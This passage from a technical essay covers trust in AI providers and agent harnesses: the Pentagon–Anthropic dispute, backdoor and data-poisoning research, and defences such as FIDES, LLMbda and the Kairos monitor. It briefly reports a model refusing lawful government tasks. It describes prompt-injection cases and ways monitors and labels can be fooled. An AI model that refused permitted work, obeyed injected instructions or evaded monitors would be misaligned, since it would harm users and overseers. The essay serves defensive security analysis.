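Suppose the Pentagon's guarantee is "Claude performs every lawful task we give it". Anthropic is in the TCB for that guarantee, because it can train Claude to refuse. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The California order describes a 2025 case in which the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

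The majority's reading of the 2018 law resembles the NSA's definition of a trusted component. Katsas wrote that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and a component likewise belongs to a TCB regardless of its maker's motives.

However, that test would cover every model provider. At the hearing in May, two judges stressed that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both points apply equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and said the difference was that it could not trust Anthropic.

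The best case for treating Anthropic differently is that it had already said which lawful tasks it would not support. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates when the military depends on a vendor. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. On the other side, CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading turns a law against malicious foreign spying into a way to pressure contractors. Henderson pointed out that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and being labelled a threat.

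The Pentagon has a good reason not to buy a model that may refuse necessary work, and Lin agreed that it could choose another vendor. But the designation also keeps contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. The D.C. majority accepted this because checking each contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors and found no sign that the Pentagon had considered using those rules.

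A customer can plan around an open refusal by reading the usage policy, testing the model and arranging a second supplier. A hidden change is a more serious supply-chain problem. Lin found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would make one, and the D.C. majority did not question the company's good intentions.

### What a provider can change after delivery

The government's technical case changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the danger was a future model that Anthropic had "poisoned".

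Evidence from Anthropic's public sector head, Thiyagu Ramasamy, explains the retreat. He said that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running in the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see the prompts. A deployed model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use. Ramasamy works for the company whose conduct was in dispute, but the government offered no evidence to contradict him.

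His account applies to Claude in national security systems. Most customers, including the furniture company with its email assistant, use a hosted API, where the provider runs the model on its own computers and has far more control.

| What could change | Hosted API | Claude in Pentagon systems | What the customer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider can replace them between two requests | Only when the Pentagon accepts a new model | Large changes in quality or style; a changed file, if the customer can check its hash |
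| Hidden instructions and filters | The provider can add them at any time | Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores | New refusals or odd behaviour, but not the cause |
| Serving software | The provider can change it at any time | Whoever runs the system controls it | Frequent or obvious faults |
| Access | The provider can suspend an account | Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, but can decline to supply the next one | Loss of service, at once |

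The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, so it did not need to find that Anthropic had a "kill switch". Both courts' technical accounts can therefore be true. Freezing a version removes the provider's power over it, but a military that wants better models has to trust the provider again at each upgrade, as a developer who pins a library does when updating it.

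### What testing can find

A provider can accidentally change a model's behaviour without touching its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults in the software and settings used to serve Claude that August and September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a compiler bug that affected how the system picked each word. Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline that users were reporting.

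The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour. At 0.8%, a customer who sent 100 test prompts would have had about a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and the answer might still have looked normal. If a provider with strong reasons to find a fault can miss it for weeks, its customers will often miss it too.

Deliberate substitution is harder to catch, because the provider can try to avoid detection. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared ways to tell whether an API is running the model it advertises. Tests that used only the text of the answers worked poorly when the substitute was the same model with its weights stored less precisely, or when the provider used the substitute for only some requests. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine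 model. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each word worked better, but many APIs don't provide them. Wu and colleagues could not be sure whether some of the routers they tested had substituted a cheaper model.

The Pentagon can test models more thoroughly than most customers can. With its cloud suppliers, it gives each new Claude model prompts that imitate real work, then compares the results with those of earlier models and people. These tests should reveal common refusals and a general loss of quality. They are much less likely to reveal a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Testers who don't know the trigger could run a million ordinary prompts without including it.

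### Poisoned training data

Someone outside the provider could also plant a backdoor. Models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from public websites, and anyone can publish a web page. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model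 learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The models behaved normally when the phrase was absent.

This doesn't show that any deployed model has a backdoor. The models were much smaller than leading commercial ones, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The researchers did not know whether the same number of documents would be enough for larger models or for more dangerous behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the provider's filters, and later training might weaken the effect.

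Even so, the result means that if the guarantee is "the model has no hidden behaviour", the TCB includes the provider's data filters and potentially anyone whose pages get through them. An honest provider could deliver a poisoned model without knowing it. A provider that wanted to poison its own model would not need to plant web pages, because it controls the whole training process.

### Ways to trust a provider less

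Customers have three main alternatives to relying on the provider's word. They can run a model with published weights themselves, use a service that runs the model inside attested hardware, or collect proof of what the provider's server returned.

| Approach | Can the provider read prompts? | Can it change the model unnoticed? | Can it cut off access? | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted open weights | No | No, once the customer has the file | No | Whoever trained the model; its training data; the customer's serving software and hardware |
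| Attested confidential serving | No, if the attested software keeps them private | No, if the customer checks the attestation | Yes | Hardware vendor; attested software; whoever trained the model |
| VET with Web Proofs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Provider; an independent notary |

**Self-hosting** gives the customer the most control. The customer can record the hash of the weights, keep the same version for years, and retrain the model if it refuses legitimate work. The Pentagon's copies of Claude had some of these advantages because Anthropic could not access them, but they ran on partner companies' platforms, so those companies were in the TCB. Self-hosting can't remove a backdoor already in the weights when they arrive, and nobody knows how to check a large model's weights for one as an auditor can check the AEGIS relay by reading its code.

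**Confidential serving** applies the hardware protection that AEGIS uses for its relay to the model itself. The attestation can cover the weights and the serving software, so a customer could confirm that today's model is the one it tested last month, even if the weights stay secret. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach et al., 2025) estimates that running a model on such hardware takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as on an ordinary system, and that the hardware can run the latest large models. The main obstacle is that the provider has to rebuild its service around the hardware. The hardware attacks described above would also apply, including the physical ones if the provider owns its servers. The hardware also wouldn't prevent a model from refusing military tasks.

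**VET**, short for Verifiable Execution Traces, addresses a different problem. Grigor and colleagues want outsiders to be able to check what an agent did when they don't trust its host, the party that runs the harness. For example, people may let an agent manage shared investments, and its developer could forge the agent's decisions for profit. VET works in three steps:

1. The agent has a public identity document, which lists its model and tools and states how to verify the output of each.
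2. As the agent runs, the host collects a proof for each call. For a model behind an API, this can be a Web Proof. The host and an independent notary set up the encrypted connection to the provider together, so that neither can complete it alone. The notary never sees the text, but signs a commitment to it.
3. The verifier checks every proof, and that the calls fit together into one consistent record. The host can hide secrets such as API keys.

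Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined record is only as strong as its parts. If Adv(*i*) is the set of attackers that the proof for component *i* can withstand, the whole agent withstands only the attackers in every set:

Adv(agent) = Adv(model) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tool *n*)

The proof for the model assumes that the provider's server behaves correctly. It shows that the server returned a given answer to a request naming a given model, but not that this model wrote the answer. If the provider substitutes a cheaper or poisoned model, the proof will still be valid. VET therefore removes the host from the TCB but not the provider.

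The framework could also accept a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, which would remove that assumption. But Grigor and colleagues estimate that such proofs multiply the computing work by 100 to 10,000, and they are practical only for models about the size of GPT-2, from 2019. Web Proofs usually take less than three times as long as a direct call.

VET also can't force a host to reveal everything, so a dishonest host could run an agent several times and publish only the result it liked. For the furniture company, which runs its own harness, the main benefit would be a signed record it could show others. If the provider's server returned a call that forwarded customers' complaints to a stranger, the company could prove where the call came from, but only after the harness had received it.

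## Tracking information flow: FIDES and the LLMbda harness

A harness doesn't have to carry out every call it receives. If it knows where the data behind a call came from, it can refuse to forward customers' complaints to a stranger, even when the model has asked it to. Information-flow control makes this possible. Dorothy Denning set out its mathematics in 1976, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* reduces it to three steps for agents:

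1. Each piece of data carries labels for its source and its secrecy.
2. Whatever the agent produces from the data inherits those labels.
3. Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

Ordinary deterministic code makes the comparison, so it avoids the weakness of a monitor that is right only 99% of the time. The guarantee holds even if an attacker completely fools the model.

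### Four labels and one email tool

In the simplest scheme, data is labeled "untrusted" if an outsider could have written it and "secret" if outsiders must not read it. Data can have both labels or neither. When an agent combines data, the result gets every label that any source had. Nobody can tell reliably which parts of a prompt influenced a model's reply, so the harness gives the reply the labels of the whole prompt.

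The table shows how this would work if the furniture company's assistant had only one tool, which could send email to anyone. The strict policy blocks the email if the prompt has either label, while the lenient policy blocks it only if the prompt has both.

| What the model has read | Label | Strict policy | Lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's opening hours | Neither | Sends | Sends |
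| A review on a public website | Untrusted | Refuses | Sends, because there is no secret to leak |
| An unpublished price list | Secret | Refuses | Sends, because no outsider could have planted the request |
| A customer's email | Both | Refuses | Refuses |

If a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to forward other people's complaints and the model follows it, the harness blocks the call under either policy, however the email is worded. But it would also block a legitimate reply to the customer, so four labels are too few for this assistant.

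A label can list who may read the data instead of marking it as secret. Alice's complaint would have the label {company, Alice}, and Bob's would have {company, Bob}. If the model has read only Alice's complaint, the harness can let it reply to her. If it has read both, only the company appears on both lists, so the harness won't send the draft to either customer without approval. As long as the labels are right, this prevents one customer's complaint from slipping into a reply to another. To avoid needing approval, the company would have to handle each customer in a separate conversation.

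Microsoft gives a similar example with no attacker. An agent reads one colleague's sales figures, then drafts an answer to a question from another colleague who isn't allowed to see them. The reader lists stop the agent from sending that answer on its own.

### How FIDES hides data from the model

A single untrusted email can stop an ordinary agent from doing anything else of consequence, because the email stays in the prompt and affects the label of every later call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, address this with FIDES, a design from Microsoft that keeps such data out of the prompt. Its planner is the part of the harness that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. It works as follows:

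1. A tool returns a result in which each field has its own label. For example, an email's date might be trusted and its text untrusted.
2. The planner compares each field's label with that of the conversation so far. If a field would make the conversation less trusted or more secret, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can use that name as an input to a later tool call. The planner substitutes the real text when it makes the call.
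4. To summarise the text or extract something from it, the planner can pass it to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable and inherits the labels of what the second model read.
5. If the main model has to see a variable to choose its next step, the planner can reveal it, but the conversation then takes on the variable's labels.
6. Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels against the policy.

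In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which combines a main model with a quarantined one. Unlike that pattern, FIDES hides only the data that would change the conversation's label, so the main model can still use the rest.

An employee might ask the email assistant to summarise three complaints and send the summary to a manager. The main model can plan this without reading any of the complaints. It fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the variable holding the summary to the manager. Because FIDES protects the choice of action, no complaint can change the recipient. FIDES doesn't protect the quality of the text, so a malicious complaint could still spoil the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model leave everything out.

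Other tasks require a decision, such as opening a case if a customer wants a refund. For these, the planner can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker can still cause the wrong answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy may accept the answer. FIDES can include the answer's type in its labels so that policies can take it into account. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

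Their threat model is narrower than the cases in earlier sections. The attacker can tamper with the data that tools fetch and can see the effects of some tool calls. The models, system prompt and tool descriptions are trusted. If a malicious tool server put an instruction in a tool's description, FIDES would treat it as trusted text.

### What FIDES proves

Costa and colleagues prove that their method of tracking labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two possible states of the data that the agent's tools can reach, and write *d*₁ =_L *d*₂ if they contain the same public data. Let *g* be the combined effect of the calls the agent made when it started from *d*₁. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every *d*₂ with *d*₁ =_L *d*₂:

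*g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂)

If the sequence of calls stays the same, changing the secrets cannot change the resulting public data. The property does not cover what an outsider could infer from the choice of calls. Suppose the email assistant looks up a law firm's website only when a complaint threatens legal action. The request contains nothing from the complaint, but anyone who sees the request can guess that a customer has threatened to sue.

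A stronger property, noninterference, would cover this too, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially ban publicly visible actions once a tool might have read a secret. Their proof assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and it doesn't cover information leaked through timing.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents on 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with prompt injections planted in the data they read. The attacker has 36 possible goals. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024 that are now far behind the best.

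The table gives the average share of tasks completed across the four environments when there was no attack. The attack counts are for GPT-4o only, and exclude cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had wrongly counted as successes.

| Agent | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 84% | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 42% | 44% | 0 |
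| FIDES without policy checks | 61% | 78% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% | 61% | 0 |

Policy checks stopped the attacks on both designs, but the ordinary agent completed only about half as many tasks with them. FIDES recovered some of the lost tasks, and more with o1, which was better at using variables. Its completion rate was still 23 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent with the same model. Part of that loss is intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which a policy against prompt injection should prevent.

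The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it seems. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were certain to cover the attacks in the test. A company has no such list of future attacks. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks. The researchers reviewed such cases across all the designs and excluded calls that the policy had blocked, messages that it permitted, and attacks that only changed the agent's answer, such as making it praise a particular hotel. FIDES doesn't try to prevent attacks of that last kind, although a user could lose money by following the advice.

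### A programming language for agents

The proof for FIDES is about a mathematical description of its loop, and a programmer could make a mistake when implementing that description. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a harness with proofs about its actual code. The first version of the paper appeared in February and a revision in July.

LLMbda extends a lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built almost entirely from functions, with the operations an agent needs. A program can send a message to a model, receive the reply, and run code the model has written. It can also fork a conversation, working on a copy and then returning to the original, or clear a conversation to start from an empty one. To consult a quarantined model, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy, and sends its question there, so the untrusted text never enters the main conversation.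 FIDES builds this separation into its planner, whereas in LLMbda the programmer decides where to use it.

Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the conversation. The interpreter, which runs LLMbda code, also keeps a label for the current point in the program. This label records which data influenced the decision to reach that point, so it covers the leaks that explicit secrecy ignores. In the law firm example, the assistant looks up the website only because of the contents of a secret complaint. Everything it produces on that path therefore counts as secret, and a web tool that accepts only public inputs will reject the request.

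### What noninterference means

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described noninterference in 1982. It means that if someone changes only the data an observer isn't allowed to see, the observer notices no difference. Applied to untrusted data, the same definition means that an attacker who rewrites every untrusted input cannot change anything the program labels as trusted.

Agents complicate this in two ways. First, the model's replies are partly random, so the definition has to compare the probabilities of outcomes. Second, a program may run forever or a policy check may stop it, and whether it finishes can depend on a secret. Garby and colleagues allow this one kind of leak, as most systems for tracking information flow do.

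Let *C* be a conversation, *e* a program and *m* the highest label the observer may see. Write *C*₀ ~*m* *C*₁ if two conversations look the same to this observer, and likewise for programs. Let ⟦*C*, *e*⟧*m* be the probabilities of the final outcomes as the observer sees them. These may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the program doesn't finish. The theorem states that, for every label *m*:

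If *C*₀ ~*m* *C*₁ and *e*₀ ~*m* *e*₁, then ⟦*C*₀, *e*₀⟧*m* ⌣ ⟦*C*₁, *e*₁⟧*m*

The symbol ⌣ means "is compatible with". Two sets of probabilities are compatible if some third set, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both for every outcome. To test this, take the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome and add them up. For example, suppose a program publishes "yes" or "no" after reading one of two secrets:

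| | "Yes" | "No" | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Secret B | 55% | 40% | 5% |

The larger figures, 60% and 40%, add up to 100%, so the two rows are compatible, and the observer could attribute the whole difference to runs that didn't finish. If secret B instead gave "yes" 40% of the time and "no" 55%, the larger figures would be 60% and 55%, which add up to 115%. The secret would then be influencing the answer itself, which the theorem rules out.

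If a program always finishes, the two rows must be identical. Otherwise, half the sum of the differences in the answer columns is at most the average chance of not finishing. In the table, both are 7.5%. A program that often stops at policy checks could therefore leak a noticeable amount of information, and an attacker who can trigger many runs could learn more.

The proof uses a version of the program that skips each step as soon as its label is too high for the observer. This version behaves identically for both secrets because it never does anything that depends on them. It also produces each outcome at least as often as the real program, since skipping steps never makes it less likely to finish. Its probabilities can therefore serve as the third set in the definition.

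### An interpreter that is also the harness

The LLMbda interpreter is written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write theorems and proofs that a computer checks. The same Lean program runs the agent's code, tracks the labels and calls the model. Garby and colleagues believe it is the first agent harness with machine-checked security theorems about the program that runs.

One of these theorems shows that the interpreter produces each outcome with the probability that the language's mathematical definition assigns to it. The noninterference theorem therefore applies to every agent written in LLMbda, including any code the model generates during a run, so the programmer doesn't need a new proof for each agent.

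The proofs treat the model as a source of random text, with probabilities that depend only on the conversation it receives. They don't assume that its replies are sensible or safe. The proofs don't cover the code that sends the conversation over the network.

### Endorsement

Noninterference alone would make some useful tasks impossible. If an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice file, which an outsider may have written. LLMbda has an operation called endorsement, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Because endorsement is an explicit instruction in the program, a reviewer can find each place where the agent relies on outside data.

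The risk depends on what the program endorses. Suppose the email assistant sorts complaints into eight categories and endorses only the category. An attacker can then influence which of the eight values is chosen, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but can't insert a sentence. Endorsing an account number is riskier because it has no such short list of possible values.

Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot expose secrets, whatever untrusted data the attacker supplies. Endorsement removes only the protection against untrusted influence. It also has no effect inside code built from untrusted text, because the results keep the label of the code that produced them. A careless endorsement earlier in the program could remove that label. To prevent this, the researchers describe an optional version that refuses to endorse a value derived from an earlier endorsement, but they haven't yet formally defined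 its guarantees.

### The banking benchmark

To test the language, Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori. Its main model writes a complete program for the task before the agent reads any outside data. First drafts often contain errors, and an error message from a real run could carry an attacker's text back to the model. Randori therefore tests its drafts on invented data, then writes the final program for the real account.

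The evaluation used AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2 from 2025 and two Chinese models from 2026, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. It combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each combination three times per model, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Randori resisted the attack in all but two of those runs.

They also reran CaMeL, which they describe as a leading dual-LLM defence, on two of the models. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

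| Agent | Policy checks | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | On | 75% | 65% |
| CaMeL | Off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL | On | 38% | 38% |

Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori is as useful as CaMeL run without its checks. But they used only 16 tasks, which gives margins of error of ±19 to ±27 percentage points, so they could have missed a fairly large difference. Under attack, Randori completed 65% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and 59% with MiMo-v2.5, compared with 71% and 72% for unchecked CaMeL. The CaMeL figures exclude some runs that didn't finish.

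The comparison with CaMeL with checks also gives Randori an advantage, because Randori's policies are less strict and its programs may use endorsement. Without endorsement, Randori's score fell from 75% to 63% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5. It still did better than CaMeL with checks, but by a smaller margin.

The attacks were a weak test of the labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed an action that the agent's program would never contain, so writing the program in advance was enough to stop it. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted the attack in 617 of the 622 attacked runs that finished. The noninterference theorem is therefore better evidence for LLMbda's label tracking than the benchmark. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's tracking missed some information flows, a kind of error that their proofs rule out for LLMbda.

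### How an attack can succeed although the theorem holds

Randori's two failures both occurred with GPT-5.2, on the same task and under the same attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's program endorsed the details from the file, and the payment went through.

The interpreter worked correctly: the labels showed that the payment details came from an untrusted file, and the program then endorsed them, declaring them trusted, as the language allows. Without endorsement, the harness blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked a genuine bill. Labels can't distinguish the two because both have the same source. To tell them apart, an employee could confirm the account number, or the company could accept invoices only from a system that verifies suppliers.

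Dongol (2026) argues in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that noninterference is the wrong standard for useful agents, since users want outside content to influence what an agent does and often ask it to disclose data. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks beyond those of the reference agent. Disclosures that are part of the plan then don't count as failures, and nobody has to write a release policy for each task.

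Dongol uses Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker, to show that a "fence" makes any plan relatively secure. Once the agent reads untrusted content, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could misuse. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts during the run. A fence would also stop the email assistant from replying once it had read a complaint. And if the plan itself discloses too much, the reference agent does too, so the plan still counts as relatively secure.

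### What takes the model's place

Removing the model from the TCB means trusting other components instead. An attacker can no longer succeed just by fooling the model, but can still exploit a mistake in any of those components.

| Now trusted | How a failure could break the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Interpreter or planner | It could lose a label or skip a check |
| Labels | An outsider's text could arrive marked as trusted |
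| Policy | It could permit a harmful call |
| Endorsements | The program could accept an attacker's data as trusted |
| Tool servers | They could misbehave after the check, as postmark-mcp did |
| Model provider | It could leak prompts, or carry text from one conversation into another |

LLMbda provides strong evidence about the interpreter, but it still depends on the Lean software, an operating system and the unproved network code. In the benchmark, all the banking tools were simulated inside LLMbda. Garby and colleagues name this as a limitation, since real agents use tools and data outside the program.

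**Labels** are harder to get right because they depend on facts about the outside world. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in Microsoft Agent Framework. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's output as trusted and public, so an attacker's text could pass every check. Microsoft is considering a stricter default and has asked developers for feedback.

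Even deliberate labels can be too simple. Microsoft reports that it and GitHub extended GitHub's tool server to mark content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. But anything a worm like Hades wrote to a private repository would carry a trusted label.

Label tracking also can't protect against malicious code in the harness. The poisoned releases of Microsoft Agent Framework didn't need to make a tool call that FIDES could check.

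A **policy** can have gaps that no proof about the interpreter will reveal. Randori's policy for immediate payments requires a trusted recipient, but its policy for newly scheduled payments requires only a trusted amount. Garby and colleagues deliberately simplified the policies for a prototype. If the same policies governed a real bank account, an outsider's text could determine who received a scheduled payment even though the noninterference theorem held.

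The **provider** still reads every conversation, regardless of its labels. The proofs also assume that each reply depends only on the conversation the harness sends. A dishonest provider could store text from a quarantined conversation and use it in its next reply to the main model. The harness could not detect this, so it would not label that reply as untrusted.

The **model** is no longer in the TCB for "no untrusted data chooses who gets paid", provided that the program contains no endorsements and the policy covers every payment tool. It is still in the TCB for "money goes only where the user intended". In Randori, the harness trusts the program that the main model writes, because the model hasn't yet read any outside data. A model with a backdoor could write an attacker's account number into that program, and the number would pass the check. Endorsements have the same weakness, because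 the model decides where to put them.

For the furniture company, information-flow control would be most useful for keeping one customer's complaint out of a reply to another. The mail host already records who sent and received each message, so the harness could fill in most reader lists automatically if the host verifies senders' addresses. An employee would still have to label the price lists and other internal documents.

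## Monitors outside the agent: Kairos, Trinity and AgentKernel

FIDES and LLMbda track labels inside the harness, so a company has to modify or replace its harness to use them, which it usually can't do with a closed-source agent. Coding agents raise another problem because they write and run scripts. A harness that checks tool calls can inspect the command that starts a script, but not what the script does next.

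The alternative is to treat the whole agent as untrusted, including its model, tools, memory and every process it starts, and to check only what leaves it. As *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues, the check must cover every path out of the agent, and it can't be a rule in the prompt, where untrusted text could override it.

### What Kairos checks

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe a monitor for unmodified agents, which they built and tested. The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system. It can affect the outside world only through three channels:

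- The file channel leads to the user's working folder.
- The network channel passes through a proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic.
- The control channel is the terminal where the user gives the task and receives the answer.

A tool call and a script look the same to the monitor, because both arrive as file operations or network requests. If a poisoned library in the harness tried to send stolen keys to an attacker, that request would have to pass the monitor too.

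The design rests on three assumptions:

1. The agent has no other way to reach the outside world.
2. The model provider does not work with the attacker. The monitor logs traffic to the provider but always lets it through.
3. The host computer and the monitor are trustworthy and work correctly.

If these are true, three guarantees hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent:

1. Every effect that leaves the microVM passes through the monitor.
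2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. If the monitor refuses an effect, nobody outside ever observes it.

Hempel and colleagues define the TCB as the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. For a secrecy guarantee, the TCB must also include the model provider, because the provider receives the prompts. A company could remove the provider from the TCB by running the model inside the microVM. The monitor can read nearly everything the agent sends, much as an API router can, so a compromised monitor could leak that data.

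These three guarantees don't ensure that the monitor makes good decisions, since a monitor that released everything would satisfy them all. Hempel and colleagues therefore treat the choice of what to release as a separate problem, for which they offer measurements but no guarantee.

### How Kairos decides

The operator, who deploys the monitor, writes a policy that names the trusted sources, the sensitive data and who may receive it. For each effect, the monitor asks three questions:

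1. Does a rule forbid it? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source?
3. May the destination receive the data?

If the last two answers are yes, the monitor releases the effect. Otherwise it passes the decision to an "oracle", which is a separate LLM by default but could be a person.

If an employee tells the email assistant to send the company's opening hours to a particular address, the monitor can release the message because the address came from the employee. A reply to a complaint uses an address from a customer's email, so the oracle would normally have to decide whether to release the reply.

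Kairos could also have caught the blind copies that postmark-mcp added, because the extra recipient came from the package's code and not from a trusted source. The server would have had to run inside the microVM, and the policy would have had to recognise the blind-copy field in a request to Postmark as a value that needs checking.

The monitor can't follow data through the model, so it compares text. It treats a value as trusted if it matches one from a trusted source, ignoring spaces and capital letters. If the agent rewrites a trusted value, the monitor finds no match and defers, which is safe. But it may also fail to recognise a rewritten secret and release it. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that a hijacked agent does not deliberately disguise data. Without this assumption, only the three guarantees above remain.

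### Holding an action until more is known

A harmful action often looks legitimate at first. In an example from the paper, an agent setting up a project reads a stranger's guide, which tells it to install a hook that runs whenever the agent saves changes with Git. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing them all would break legitimate work. Kairos handles the hook as a transaction, which it can later complete or cancel:

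1. The monitor writes the hook to a temporary copy of the folder, which only the agent sees.
2. The agent continues working and saves its changes, which runs the hook.
3. The hook tries to send the user's private key to a stranger, and the policy refuses.
4. The oracle sees this attempt in the record and discards the hook. The user's real folder never contained it.

If the hook had turned out to be harmless, the oracle could have released it, and the monitor would have copied the changes into the real folder.

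The monitor can also hold a network request that changes something elsewhere and give the agent a stand-in reply. This doesn't work when the agent needs the real reply, for example to read a web page, so the oracle has to decide on those requests immediately. Cancelling a transaction doesn't erase it from the agent's context, so the monitor tells the agent what was discarded. The prototype can keep only one transaction open at a time. If another action needs to be held, the oracle has to decide on the open transaction first, perhaps before the evidence has appeared.

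The oracle judges untrusted text, so an attacker can try to influence its decisions through that text. Hempel and colleagues limit the damage by letting it decide only deferred effects, never ones that a rule forbids. They leave it out of the TCB because the three guarantees hold whatever it decides. But it is in the TCB for the guarantee "no customer email reaches a stranger", which one wrong decision could break.

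### Security and overhead

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo and two related benchmarks, AgentDyn and AutoDojo. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must keep changing its plan. In AutoDojo, an LLM rewrites each attack over six rounds to get past the defence. The figures without Kairos for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from the benchmarks' own publications.

| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, without → with Kairos | Tasks completed when not attacked, without → with Kairos |
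|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, CaMeL allowed 0.2% of attacks, fewer than Kairos, but completed 38.0% of tasks. Progent, which restricts tool calls with a policy written by an LLM, allowed 11.5% of attacks and completed 78.2% of tasks. Progent allowed 7.7% of AutoDojo's adaptive attacks, slightly fewer than Kairos.

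The Kairos paper also tests a strict version that refuses everything the full system would defer to the oracle. This version was about as secure on AgentDojo but completed only 42.7% of tasks. The policy therefore provided most of the security, and the oracle allowed Kairos to complete more tasks. When there was no attack, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the oracle wrongly refused only one of the rest.

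Deferral works less well on longer tasks. On AgentDyn under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Tasks kept 90% of their usual success rate when they continued past one held effect, and 62% when they continued past two or more.

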